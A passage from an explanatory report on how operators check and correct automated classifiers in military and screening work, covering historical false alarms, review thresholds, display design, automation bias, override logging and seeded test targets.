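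By his account, Petrov decided within about five minutes. He expected a real attack to begin with hundreds of missiles, since five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He also knew that the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Staff who watched the satellites' optical images had seen no missiles, though poor viewing conditions limited what those images could show. Ground radars, a more independent check, could not detect missiles until later in the flight. Petrov made his judgement before the radars could confirm it, and they then detected no missiles.

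Soviet investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which triggered the satellite's sensors as the heat of rocket engines would. The same reflections could produce all five reported launches, so the reports were not five independent pieces of evidence. The small number of launches still helped Petrov tell a fault from an attack. Suppose that one real attack in a hundred would begin with only five missiles, while one fault in five would produce about that many reports. Five reports would then be 20 times as likely given a fault as given an attack.

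Petrov later said that he had put the chances of a real attack at about fifty-fifty. If so, he was weighing consequences as well as probabilities when he made his report. Passing on a false attack could have contributed to a nuclear war, whereas dismissing a real one would have left the leadership with less warning time.

General Yury Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, also described the false alarm publicly in the 1990s, after years of secrecy. But Petrov's later interviews, including one with David Hoffman of *The Washington Post* in 1999, are the main source for what he thought, how confident he felt and how quickly he decided. Petrov said that his superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log during the alarm, so there may be no full written record from that night to compare with his memory.

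Petrov's report may have kept a dangerous situation from getting worse, but the evidence does not show that he alone prevented a nuclear war. In Hoffman's account, the warning had already reached the General Staff automatically, and Russia has since said that a decision to retaliate would have required confirmation from several systems. Nobody can know what Petrov's superiors would have done without his report.

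### What is known about Minab

On 28 February 2026 a strike hit a girls' primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Iranian officials said it killed well over a hundred people, most of them children. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. *The New York Times* reported in March that a preliminary American military inquiry had found American forces responsible, and that the officers who prepared the target had used outdated information about the building, which had once belonged to the compound.

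Press reports have also described American forces using the Maven software to help select targets during the campaign, but this does not show that Maven or any other AI system selected the school. The preliminary findings, as reported, do not establish whether software proposed the building, gave it a priority or could have detected that the entry was old. Nor do they establish who reviewed it, or for how long. Outdated information could have caused the same mistake with a paper list. A timeline like the one for *Vincennes* would require records of what the software displayed and what the reviewers did with it.

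### Which checks the crews had, and which they used

| Incident | What misled people | Independent check | Did they use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes* | An IFF reply from elsewhere; spoken reports of a descent | Altitude on the consoles; a second IFF query; the crew of *Sides* | They made the query but kept the label; they did not use the others |
| Patriot and the Tornado | A wrong classification; no IFF reply | Headquarters, without a direct link; waiting for the flight path to change | No |
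| *Gettysburg* | No IFF reply, because of an unrecognised fault | The carrier's knowledge of which jets were still flying; other ships' tracks | Not in time |
| NORAD | Test data on live screens | Radar and satellite stations | Yes, within minutes |
| Petrov | False launch reports from satellites | Ground radars | Only after he had decided |

Time alone does not explain who judged correctly. Petrov took about five minutes and NORAD about six, but the *Vincennes* captain had nearly four, and his adviser could have read the altitude in a second or two. NORAD's officers knew where to find data that the fault had not affected, and had staff free to ask for it. The Patriot crew had no comparable source available. On *Gettysburg*, nobody on watch knew that the IFF needed checking.

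The consequences of waiting also differed. Petrov and the NORAD officers reported to people who would make the final decision. The captains and the Patriot crew had to decide themselves whether to fire, and thought people on their own side would die if they waited too long. Petrov's patience is therefore a poor standard for judging a crew that has one minute to decide.

These cases are also a poor guide to how often people misread or correct their systems. Inquiries follow deaths and international crises, while a sonar operator who rejects a false contact leaves at most a log entry. The famous successes are known because mistakes could have led to nuclear war, and in Petrov's case because people talked about it years later.

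Studying only accidents can make a useful check look useless. Suppose crews receive 1,000 false warnings and check 900 of them against a second sensor. They act wrongly on nine of the warnings they check and on ten of the 100 they do not, causing 19 accidents. Investigators who study only those accidents will find that crews made the check in nearly half of them. They would also need to count the 981 warnings that did not lead to accidents to discover that the check reduced the risk of a wrong decision from 10% to 1%.

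## Dividing the work and designing the display

The crews in these incidents had one or two contacts to judge and very little time. A sonar analyst may have too many contacts to review, none of them urgent. If 600 contacts arrive in an hour and each review takes 20 seconds, one operator can examine 180 of them, or 30%. Somebody has to decide beforehand which ones the operator will see and what will happen to the rest.

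Even 180 is optimistic, because contacts don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random, the average wait before a review begins is

wait = 20 seconds × load ÷ (2 × (1 − load))

where the load is the share of the operator's time that reviews take up. With 90 reviews an hour, the average wait is 10 seconds. With 162 it is 90 seconds, with 175 it is nearly six minutes, and at 180 the queue keeps growing. An operator whose deadline is the end of the day can work close to full capacity, but one whose deadline is a minute away cannot.

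### Choosing which contacts to review

Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, analyse a rule with two thresholds. The software accepts a contact as a target if its score reaches the upper threshold, rejects it if the score is below the lower one, and sends the rest to a person. They assume that scores are calibrated and that reviewers never make mistakes. The expected number of misses is then the sum of the scores of the contacts the software rejects, and the expected number of false alarms is the sum of one minus the score for each contact it accepts.

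Suppose the 600 contacts have these scores:

| Score | Contacts | Mines among them |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 18 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 |
| 10% | 60 | 6 |
| 2% | 100 | 2 |
| 0.25% | 400 | 1 |

Moving either threshold changes the workload, but each affects a different kind of error:

| Thresholds | Scores sent to the operator | Reviews | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% and 50% | 80 | 3 | 2 |
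| Lower threshold reduced | 2%, 10% and 50% | 180 | 1 | 2 |
| Upper threshold raised | 10%, 50% and 90% | 100 | 3 | 0 |
| Upper threshold reduced | 10% only | 60 | 3 | 12 |

To make as few errors as possible, the operator should review the contacts with scores closest to 50%. Muric and Minton explain that a perfect review reduces the expected number of errors by the probability that the automatic decision would have been wrong, which is highest near 50%.

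They leave unequal losses to others, but the extension is short. If a miss causes a loss of *M* and a false alarm a loss of *F*, reviewing a contact with probability *p* saves the smaller of *p* × *M* and (1 − *p*) × *F*. This saving is greatest when *p* is *F* ÷ (*M* + *F*). In the harbour example, where a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, that is about 2%. An operator with time for only 100 reviews should use them all on contacts scored 2%, and the crew should treat everything with a higher score as a mine. The total loss is then 116 units, compared with about 150 if the operator reviews the 100 highest-scored contacts. Listing the highest scores first puts the least useful reviews at the top, although it may still be the right order for sending out divers.

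Muric and Minton's main formula counts only the targets found, so software could maximise it by labelling every contact a target. Their simulations avoid this by using F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. With 10,000 simulated scores, mostly near 0 or 1, the best thresholds gave an F1 of about 0.93 when people reviewed 20% of cases, and further reviews brought diminishing gains.

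The assumption of perfect reviewers matters more. Suppose the operator from the harbour example, who keeps 85% of mines and 10% of clutter, handles the 180 reviews in the second row of the table, which include 18 mines. The operator would reject 2.7 mines and keep 16 harmless objects, so most of the errors would come from the review. The total cost would be 203 units, only slightly below the 214 from treating every contact scored 2% or more as a mine without review. If the same operator required less evidence, and kept 98% of mines and 42% of clutter, the cost would fall to 138. Hiring a second operator would achieve little until the first one's criterion was corrected.

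### Errors that nobody reviews

Even with perfect reviewers, two false alarms and one miss remain in that second row, because the software classifies those contacts without the operator. There can be many more errors if the classifier is confidently wrong. Suppose five mines of a new type appear each hour and the software scores them like rocks, at 0.25%. They join the 400 contacts at the bottom of the list and are all missed, but the formula still predicts one miss. Sending somewhat more contacts to the operator wouldn't catch them, because the additional contacts would be those with scores just outside the thresholds.

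Muric and Minton also applied their method to real software that decides whether two records match. They calculated an F1 above 0.985 when people reviewed fewer than 3% of the pairs. But they had no independent answers for these pairs, so they calculated the errors from the software's scores. A wrong match with a score of 0.99 would have counted as 99% right. They present the result as showing that the procedure works on real scores, not as a measurement of accuracy.

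A crew can look for confident errors by setting aside some reviews for contacts chosen at random. Reviewing 20 of the 400 lowest-scored contacts each hour would give a perfect reviewer a 23% chance of seeing at least one of the new mines in any hour, and an 87% chance over an eight-hour watch. The crew must give up 20 other reviews to make time for these. If missing a mine would be very serious, it can reasonably skip reviewing contacts scored 50%, since it would treat those as mines anyway.

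### Who looks first

Allen and Kessel's 2003 report for Canada's defence research agency, *The Roles of Human Operator and Machine in Decision Aid Strategies for Target Detection*, concerns a further choice, which is how to divide detection between the two. There are four common arrangements:

- *Machine first:* the operator sees the software's marks and reviews only those.
- *Operator first:* the operator judges each object, then sees the software's label and may change the answer.
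- *Two independent readings:* neither sees the other's answer, and a fixed rule combines them.
- *Machine as second reader:* the operator searches everything, then looks again at whatever only the software flagged.

The table applies them to the harbour example, with 2,000 objects, 20 mines and 20 seconds per look. It assumes that the operator's errors are unrelated to the classifier's. Where the operator looks again, the ranges cover every way of settling the disagreements.

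| Arrangement | Operator's time | Mines found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine first | 39 minutes | 15.3 | 9.9 |
| Operator first | 12.7 hours | 15.3 to 19.7 | 9.9 to 287 |
| Two readings, both must say "mine" | 11.1 hours | 15.3 | 9.9 |
| Two readings, either may say "mine" | 11.1 hours | 19.7 | 287 |
| Machine as second reader | 11.6 hours | 17 to 19.7 | 198 to 287 |

Requiring the operator and the classifier to agree gives the same result as running the classifier first, but takes 17 times as long. The extra hours are worthwhile only if the crew also acts on mines that the operator finds and the classifier misses.

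That comparison favours machine first, because it assumes that the software's marks don't influence the operator. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search* (2016) describes an experiment by Krupinski and colleagues in which radiology residents looked briefly at chest X-rays with a circle drawn on them. The circle helped them distinguish tumours from other spots inside it, but they detected fewer tumours outside it. Tumours were inside the circle in only half of the trials, so the circle gave no useful information about whether there was a tumour and changed the results only by directing attention. The paper proposes softer highlighting instead of a hard boundary.

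Automated marks influence experts too. In *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*, Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) tested 12 expert analysts of radar images with software that marked possible targets. When a larger share of the marks were correct, the analysts found more targets but also raised more false alarms. This is consistent with analysts accepting marks more readily without getting better at telling correct marks from incorrect ones. Setter and colleagues recommend giving analysts valid figures for the software's reliability.

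Marking possible targets on a display doesn't always help operators. In an American test, operators searched radar images for a missile launcher, and software had boxed four candidates on each image. At a resolution of four feet, the boxes made operators more confident but not faster or more accurate. Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, warn that unreliable digital imagery laid over a soldier's view may sometimes interfere with performance.

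If operators make a judgement before they see the system's label, the label can't influence that first judgement, but it can still influence their final one. The face-matching, aircraft and mine-detection experiments described earlier all used this order. In the face-matching experiment, people still accepted many of the system's wrong corrections. None of the three compared this order with showing the label at the start, so they don't measure how much it helps.

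If recording a first judgement adds five seconds per contact, an operator can review 144 contacts an hour instead of 180. A crew short of time can ask for a first judgement only on the contacts that the software refers. That judgement is only partly independent, because the operator knows that the software selected the contact. Mixing in some randomly chosen contacts makes the referral less informative to the operator.

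The best evidence on double reading comes from breast screening, where many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women (Lång and colleagues, 2023), software sent most mammograms to one radiologist and only the highest-risk ones to two. With the software, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under ordinary double reading, and made 44% fewer readings. They could see the software's marks, so the trial did not test independent judgement, but it does suggest that a second reading is more useful on some images than on others.

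Mammography also provides evidence on using the machine as second reader. Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied American clinics where radiologists were supposed to read each mammogram before looking at the software's marks. After clinics introduced the software, false alarms rose from 9.8% to 12.8% of women without cancer, while the share of cancers found did not rise significantly. That software was much weaker than today's. This arrangement is also weak because the operator must first search without the machine's help. According to *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, sonar operators often inspect an entire dataset without encountering a threat, and people search poorly when targets are that rare.

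### Showing how confident the software is

A display that shows confidence should help operators decide which labels to check. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), published in *Cognitive Research*, tested this with 131 students. In each of 200 missions, they had up to 25 seconds to choose between two uncrewed vehicles based on travel time, fuel and how easily others could discover the vehicle. A software aid recommended one and was right 75% of the time. For about half the students, its recommendations were also labelled "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant 90% and 60%.

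Students who saw the confidence information were no more accurate or faster than those who did not, but they did use it. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of its advice, both right and wrong, and took longer to decide. Their criterion for agreeing changed, but their ability to tell right advice from wrong did not change significantly.

This is weaker evidence against showing confidence than it may seem, because showing it could have improved decisions only slightly. Suppose a student can, on their own, tell right advice from wrong with a sensitivity of 1.5. An ideal decision-maker with that sensitivity would choose correctly in about 82% of missions if they knew only that the aid is right 75% of the time, and in about 85% if they knew which advice was 90% likely to be right and which was 60% likely. An experiment with groups of 67 and 64 people could easily miss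 a difference that small.

Confidence is more useful when it varies more. The 2024 paper describes a study by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in which pilots used an aid to deal with ice on their aircraft. Its advice was right 89% of the time at high confidence and only 25% at low confidence. Pilots who saw its confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. Some rejected all low-confidence advice. They lost the advice that was right, but this was a good policy when only 25% of it was right, and would have been a poor one at 60%.

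Graded warnings have also helped people who were doing another task at the same time. The paper suggests that people may depend more on such information when they have less time to check. This could apply to a sonar operator with several contacts, but the experiment with students used only one task.

A second change to the display worked better. In half the missions, the students could see how the aid had scored each vehicle, including which conditions it had counted and how much each had changed the score. If the aid had not counted rain on the route, for example, its graph had no rain symbol. Showing this information, usually called *transparency*, made the students faster and more accurate, and they reported a lower workload. The gain came from accepting more of the correct advice. They did not reject significantly more of the wrong advice, even though the aid's mistakes were visible on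 the screen.

People can also rely on a transparent display instead of checking the aid's advice. In a related experiment, participants could give up some of their payment to verify the advice with a calculator. Those with a more transparent display used the calculator less, and their decisions were no more accurate.

### What the operator needs in order to check a label

A common way to explain a neural network's label is a *heat map*, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the label. *AI Explainability and Acceptance* (2024) tested heat maps on people classifying sonar images for mine hunting, with different levels of help from the software. The heat maps did not improve classification and made people slower, though half of the operators saw some use in them.

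A heat map over a shadow shows that the shadow mattered, which a trained operator would have guessed, but not whether the shadow is the right length for a mine. For the cylinder in the opening example, a more useful display would read "Shadow 2.1 metres, sonar 10 metres up, object 40 metres away: height 0.5 metres". The operator can measure the shadow again and repeat the calculation, which is a good way to find out whether the label is wrong. The calculation may not explain why a deep network produced the label, because the network does not necessarily use the object's height.

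In *A “Trust But Verify” Design for Course of Action Displays*, St. John, Manes and Osga, working for the U.S. Navy, apply this idea to software that recommends which aircraft should intercept an unknown one. They assume that the software's reliability depends on conditions that users can often know. The display should therefore show when to be suspicious and allow a quick check, or a deeper one when there is reason for it. St. John and Manes's 2002 work on target-recognition aids also aimed to make unreliable software useful. The interception paper analyses possible displays, drawing on interviews with four experts, but does not test whether the displays improve decisions.

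Much of their list applies to a sonar contact:

| What to show | Example | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The image with the software's marks hidden | A box drawn around a sand ripple |
| Cues behind the label | "Shadow 2.1 metres, height 0.5 metres" | An object of the wrong size |
| Sensor faults | "Magnetometer off since 14:10" | A steel object that seems to contain no iron |
| Age of the data | "Image taken five hours ago" | A clear channel that someone has since mined |
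| Unfamiliar conditions | "No gravel seabeds in the training data" | A confident label on unfamiliar clutter |
| Evidence left out | "Earlier surveys not used" | A "new" contact that has been there for years |

The line about sensor faults is easy to neglect because it is usually blank. *Gettysburg*'s watch did not know that the ship's IFF was faulty, so a missing reply looked like information about the aircraft. A display should distinguish "nothing detected" from "not working". In 2001 the American submarine *Greeneville* surfaced under the Japanese fishing vessel *Ehime Maru* and sank it. Fay notes in *All At Sea* that a unit that repeated sonar data in the control room had failed, so the people there had less sonar data.

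Even when all the sensors work, the evidence may be on another operator's screen. *Increased Information Integration in Future Undersea Command and Control* (Michailovs, 2019) describes submarine consoles that each show only their own data. The sonar console shows how quickly a contact's bearing is changing, but the console for working out the contact's course and speed does not. The sonar operator's notes on speed and classification also stay on the sonar console. A colleague who could tell from the contact's course that the classification was wrong may therefore never see that classification.

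A contact's position may be uncertain as well. Loft, Morrell and colleagues studied how this uncertainty affects the people who manage a submarine's tracks, first with students and then with expert submariners at a real combat system (*The Impact of Uncertain Contact Location on Situation Awareness and Performance*, 2016). An operator checking a label against a ferry's route needs to see the range of possible positions, because a single dot may lie on the route by chance.

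Operators who have looked away also need to know what changed. St. John (2005) describes a table that lists recent changes and highlights the affected object on the map when the user selects one. In an earlier experiment, people with this table noticed changes much faster and more reliably than people who relied on their own observation or simpler alerts. For a sonar contact, the table could show that the label changed from "rock" to "mine-like" ten minutes ago, and that the only new data came from a noisy sensor.

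More explanation does not always help operators catch errors. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite research in which explanations did not reliably stop people from accepting wrong suggestions and sometimes made them accept more. The officers in *Black Box Warfare* likewise approved more of the software's strikes when they had more detail. To find out whether an explanation helps operators check labels, a designer should attach it to some wrong labels and count how many of them the operators catch.

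### Prompts to reconsider

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two ways to slow the operator down. A *reflection machine* prompts the operator with questions, such as what else the object could be or what the software may have missed. A *defeater* warns that the output may be unreliable and requires the operator to look at other evidence before deciding. Their case is mainly philosophical. They argue that people who follow a machine against evidence they have seen are no longer exercising the judgement the organisation put them there to exercise.

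The paper addresses the objection that a prompt might introduce errors of its own by arguing that people are less likely to defer to a question, since it makes no claim about the answer. This is only partly convincing for sonar, because a question such as "Could this be a lobster pot?" may still lead an operator to reject a mine, even though it states nothing false.

The effect on the operator's time is easier to calculate. A ten-second prompt on every contact would cut the operator's capacity from 180 reviews an hour to 120. If the operator skips 60 of the contacts scored 2% and the software rejects them, the crew misses about one mine that the operator would have found. The other 120 contacts include 16.8 mines, of which the operator would wrongly reject 2.5 without prompts. To make up for the loss, the prompts must recover about 40% of those 2.5 mines without adding many false alarms.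 Jovchevski and colleagues do not show that they would.

Prompts take much less time if they appear only when they are likely to matter. Suppose one appears whenever the operator rejects a contact scored 50%. That happens about ten times an hour and takes as long as about five reviews, but it covers 1.5 of the 2.7 mines that this operator would wrongly reject in an hour. In the experiment in *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants saw a prompt to take their time and check the display carefully only if their trust was inappropriate. A defeater triggered by a sensor fault takes no time on a day without faults.

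Jovchevski and colleagues accept that operators may have no time to reflect when they must decide in seconds. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to choose between uncrewed vehicles with the help of an automated aid. With 12 seconds, people caught fewer of the aid's mistakes. A prompt to reflect that takes half of the operator's time could therefore cause the errors it is supposed to prevent.

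For such work, Jovchevski and colleagues suggest doing the reflection earlier in the operation. An air-defence crew, for example, could use the change of watch to agree on how it would notice that its IFF had failed.

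## Recording corrections and measuring whether they help

To find out whether a prompt, a display or the review itself helps, a crew has to compare the labels its operators changed with what the objects turned out to be. Memory is unreliable here because operators are more likely to hear about a mine they caught than about one they dismissed.

### What to log

A log entry for one contact might look like this:

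| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Software's label and score | "Mine", 0.62, software version 4.1 |
| Why the operator saw it | Chosen at random, not because of its score |
| Operator's first judgement | "Clutter", fairly sure, made before seeing the label |
| Final label | "Clutter" |
| Reason | "Same object in the same place on the 2023 survey" |
| Time taken | 35 seconds, with two contacts waiting |
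| Ground truth | Camera, nine days later: anchor |

The operator's first judgement, made before seeing the software's label, is easy to leave out of the log. If an operator thinks an object is a mine, sees the label "clutter" and accepts it, a log without the first judgement shows only that the operator and the software agreed. If the log includes that judgement, a supervisor can see that the operator changed their mind and, once a camera has identified the object, whether the change was a mistake.

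The list of reasons should include "looks wrong, can't say why", so that a supervisor can later count how often such hunches were right.

An air-defence crew has no time to type, but software can record labels, scores and times automatically, as the tapes on *Vincennes* did. The crew can add its reasons after the watch, preferably before anyone learns the outcome, because knowing it may change how people remember their reasons.

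### When review makes the labels more accurate

Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 contacts. The operator fixes 50 of its 100 errors but spoils 30 of its correct labels. Review has raised accuracy from 90% to 92%. If the same operator reviews the output of a better classifier, fixing and spoiling labels at the same rates, the result is different:

| | Classifier 90% accurate | Classifier 97% accurate |
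|---|---|---|
| Correct before review | 900 | 970 |
| Errors fixed (50% of errors) | 50 | 15 |
| Correct labels spoiled (3.3% of correct labels) | 30 | 32 |
| Correct after review | 920 | 953 |

With the better classifier, review lowers accuracy from 97% to about 95.3%, because an equally skilled operator has fewer errors to fix and more correct labels to change by mistake.

Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *r* the share of its errors that the operator fixes and *s* the share of its correct labels that the operator spoils. Accuracy after review is

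a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r

This is higher than *a* only if

(1 − a)r > a·s

For this operator, the two sides are equal when the classifier is 93.75% accurate. With a 99% accurate classifier, review by an operator who fixes half the errors helps only if the operator spoils fewer than about one in 200 correct labels. Both rates may change with the classifier. A better classifier's remaining errors may be harder to spot, which lowers *r*, and operators who know it is better may override it less, which lowers *s*.

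When there are only two labels, the condition is that more than half of the overrides must be right. In the first case 50 of 80 were right, and in the second only 15 of 47. A crew can therefore tell whether review beats accepting every label by checking only the overrides against ground truth, but it needs enough overrides to distinguish the result from chance. If each override had an even chance of being right, a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would still occur about 3% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 5 to 3 would be common.

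The crew can use the logged reasons to decide which kinds of override to allow. Suppose 30 of the 80 overrides cited an earlier survey, and 27 of those were right. The other 50 were based on how the image looked, and 23 were right. Allowing only the first kind would raise accuracy to 92.4%. At the same rates, it would also raise the better classifier's accuracy from 97% to about 97.5%, so review could still help if operators overrode labels only when they had evidence the software lacked. The crew should test such a rule on later contacts, because a rule chosen to fit one set of records will usually perform better on those records than on new ones.

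### Weighting the corrections by cost

Accuracy counts a missed mine and a false alarm equally. Suppose the 80 overrides divide like this:

| Override | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Mine" changed to "clutter" | 46 false alarms removed | 6 mines discarded |
| "Clutter" changed to "mine" | 4 mines recovered | 24 false alarms added |

Review has removed 22 false alarms overall but lost two mines. If a miss causes a loss of *M* and a false alarm a loss of *F*, review helps only if

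M × (mines recovered − mines discarded) + F × (false alarms removed − false alarms added) > 0

Here, review helps only if 22*F* exceeds 2*M*, which means a miss must be less than 11 times as bad as a false alarm. At the ratio of 50 used in the harbour example, review makes the overall result 78 units worse, even though it raises accuracy by two percentage points.

Overrides that changed "clutter" to "mine" saved 176 units, while those that changed "mine" to "clutter" lost 254. This crew should let operators relabel clutter as a mine freely, but require stronger evidence, such as a camera image, for the reverse. A log that recorded only total accuracy would not have shown this difference.

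### Whether people improve on the machine in experiments

The condition suggests that review will often fail where the machine is much better than the person. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the data.

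People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.23). The second difference was −0.27 on tasks that involved choosing from fixed options, as labelling a contact does. The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person (*g* = −0.54), but better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI (*g* = 0.46). The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, as is usual in sonar review.

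Two tasks from one of these experiments show the pattern. They used the same interface and participant pool, and the AI was 73% accurate on both.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the bird task, people must have fixed at least 17 of every 27 AI errors to gain 17 percentage points. In the hotel review task, they must have changed at least 4 of every 73 correct answers to wrong ones, and more if they fixed any errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. If so, *r* and *s* depend on the operator's skill with the particular kind of contact, and a crew can't use values measured on another task.

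A newer review, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found the same pattern in studies of generative AI. The researchers used AI agents to find the studies and extract their results, and checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that allowed a comparison with AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35).

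The 2024 analysis found no significant difference when the AI explained its answers, but the 2026 analysis found that people improved more over their unaided performance when it did. It also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Both 2026 findings are exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

The 2024 analysis applies more closely to sonar because most of its systems were older kinds of AI, such as classifiers, which the 2026 analysis excluded. Comparison with the better of the person or the system alone is also a demanding test, because a crew would have to know beforehand which is better. Results varied so much between experiments that neither average can predict how a given crew will do. The averages are still a good reason to doubt that adding a reviewer necessarily helps, and a crew needs its own log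 to find out whether it does.

### Finding the wrong rejections

The log's usefulness depends on its last column, the ground truth, which is scarce. If divers in the harbour example inspect only the contacts the operator kept, the log will have no ground truth for the operator's rejections, which are the overrides that could do the most harm. It will show no misses, although the 92 rejected contacts include 2.7 mines on average and the classifier never flagged another two.

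A second analyst's opinion is a weak substitute for inspection, because both analysts may misread the same shadow. The remedy is to inspect a random sample of rejected contacts. If operators choose which contacts to inspect, they will pick the doubtful ones, and inspecting those gives little information about the mines they confidently dismissed.

Random inspection takes a long time to show that few mines are being missed. If a camera examines 100 randomly chosen rejected contacts over a season and finds no mines, up to 3% of all rejected contacts could still be mines at 95% confidence, which is about the share in the harbour example.

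The crew can learn more from the same number of dives by inspecting the riskier rejections more often, for example half of those with high scores and a tenth of the rest. To estimate the total number of mines among the rejections, it counts each mine found in the first group as two and each mine found in the second as ten. This works only if the log records each contact's chance of being inspected. The same method can sample contacts the classifier never flagged, though the crew would need far more inspections to find a mine among them.

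### Inserting targets with known answers

Crews can also create ground truth by hiding known targets. Teams that clear old munitions on land bury harmless test items, called *seeds*, without telling the searchers where. When a searcher listens to a detector and decides on the spot, there is no digital record to check. ITRC's *QC and Documentation*, guidance from an American coalition of state regulators, therefore treats the instrument and its operator as one system, to be tested together with many seeds. ITRC's *Acquiring geophysical data* gives a standard of 100% detection for the seeds used to validate a survey. Even a team that finds 20 out of 20 seeds could have a true detection rate as low as 86%.

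Airports test screeners with *threat image projection*, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The software records whether the screener caught the threat and immediately shows them that it was artificial. Under European rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

Screeners can sometimes tell that the threat is artificial. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 professional screeners rate 600 images from their own airport with artificial threats added. After correcting for how they had chosen the images, the researchers found that 34% had a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray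 and 8% for threats added to bags.

The airport's average hit rate on artificial threats was 88%. If screeners caught all the unrealistic images, they caught only about 82% of the realistic ones. A mine crew that pastes the same clean cylinder into every sonar image would also get a misleadingly high hit rate, so it should use real mine images from similar seabeds.

Inserted targets may also improve the search itself by making people less likely to miss rare targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in one display out of ten. Mixing 50 known targets, each followed by feedback, into 250 ordinary displays raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays without raising false alarms. In a later experiment with two target letters, the hit rate rose from 68% to 76%.

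The benefit did not carry over to unfamiliar targets. When every inserted target was the same letter, students found that letter more often but did not get better at finding the other letter. Eye tracking showed that they looked sooner at items resembling the letter inserted most often but did not examine more of the display, which may explain the result. A crew that inserts only cylindrical mines would probably not get better at finding spherical ones.

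The experiments suggest that the improvement came from making targets seem more common, rather than from the feedback alone. In the students' main test, the insertions raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. At sea, raising it from 1% to 25% would take 320 insertions for every 1,000 sonar images, adding nearly two hours of viewing at 20 seconds per image. Fewer insertions may also help, but the experiments used letters on a screen, so they can't establish how many a sonar crew needs.

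To measure *r* and *s*, a crew can insert test contacts whose identity is known, some with the right label and some with the wrong one. Wrong labels should not be much more common than usual, or operators will learn to distrust the software. The system must reveal each test before anyone acts on it. Test data on live screens caused the false warning at NORAD in 1979, so an air-defence crew should run these tests on a simulator.

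### Retraining on the operators' corrections

Bedrock's analysts already supply labels for retraining its model. SensorMAX, a newer sonar system for hunting submarines, shortens the time between a correction and its effect. In July 2026, during the RIMPAC naval exercise off Hawaii, two American MH-60R helicopters dropped floating hydrophones that sent sound to SensorMAX. According to a press release from its maker, Lockheed Martin (2026), operators on the ground labelled new sounds, retrained the model and sent updates to the helicopters and the fleet.

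According to the company, each round of retraining takes under five minutes (Peck, 2026, *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*). That does not include the time needed to establish what made the sound. A company engineer says that in an earlier test against a training target, the software cut initial detection time by seven and a half minutes, when the company had expected about five (Fabey, *AI-enhanced sonar system proves effective in naval exercise*). Neither account gives the number of false alarms or misses. A system can detect a target sooner by requiring less evidence, so the time saved does not show that the software is any better at distinguishing submarines from other sources.

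Fast retraining is valuable if a new submarine appears and the label is right. If the label is wrong, the mistake spreads just as quickly. Suppose an operator hears a fishing boat's engine and labels it "submarine":

1. The retrained model learns to call that engine tone a submarine.
2. Ten helicopters receive the update. Each passes three boats with similar engines that day, so crews see 30 false "submarine" labels.
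3. The crews accept 24 of them, partly because the software now seems familiar with the sound.
4. The next round of retraining uses those 24 as further examples of submarines.

One mistake now looks like 25 separate identifications. The Swedish navy's "typical sound" gained support in much the same way over more than a decade, but this loop could build similar support for a mistake in a day. The sequence is hypothetical, and nothing published about the trial suggests that it happened there.

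Several precautions would break the chain. The training data should separate sounds whose source someone has confirmed from sounds an operator has only labelled, and an accepted label should not count as a new example unless independent evidence supports it. A second operator can label the sound without seeing the first label. Before an update goes out, the ground station can test it on a fixed set of known recordings, which must stay out of the training data. If the old version mistook 10 of 200 civilian vessels for submarines and the new one mistakes 24, somebody should find out why before sending the update.

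If the threat is too urgent to wait, the update can include a warning such as "Matches a sound labelled 'submarine' at 14:10, source unconfirmed". A crew would then know that agreeing with the software adds no evidence for the original operator's judgement.

The crew also needs to be able to undo an update. Lockheed Martin advertises that SensorMAX keeps a full record of where its data came from. Once somebody discovers that a label was wrong, such a record could help trace which versions used it.

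### Why before-and-after figures mislead

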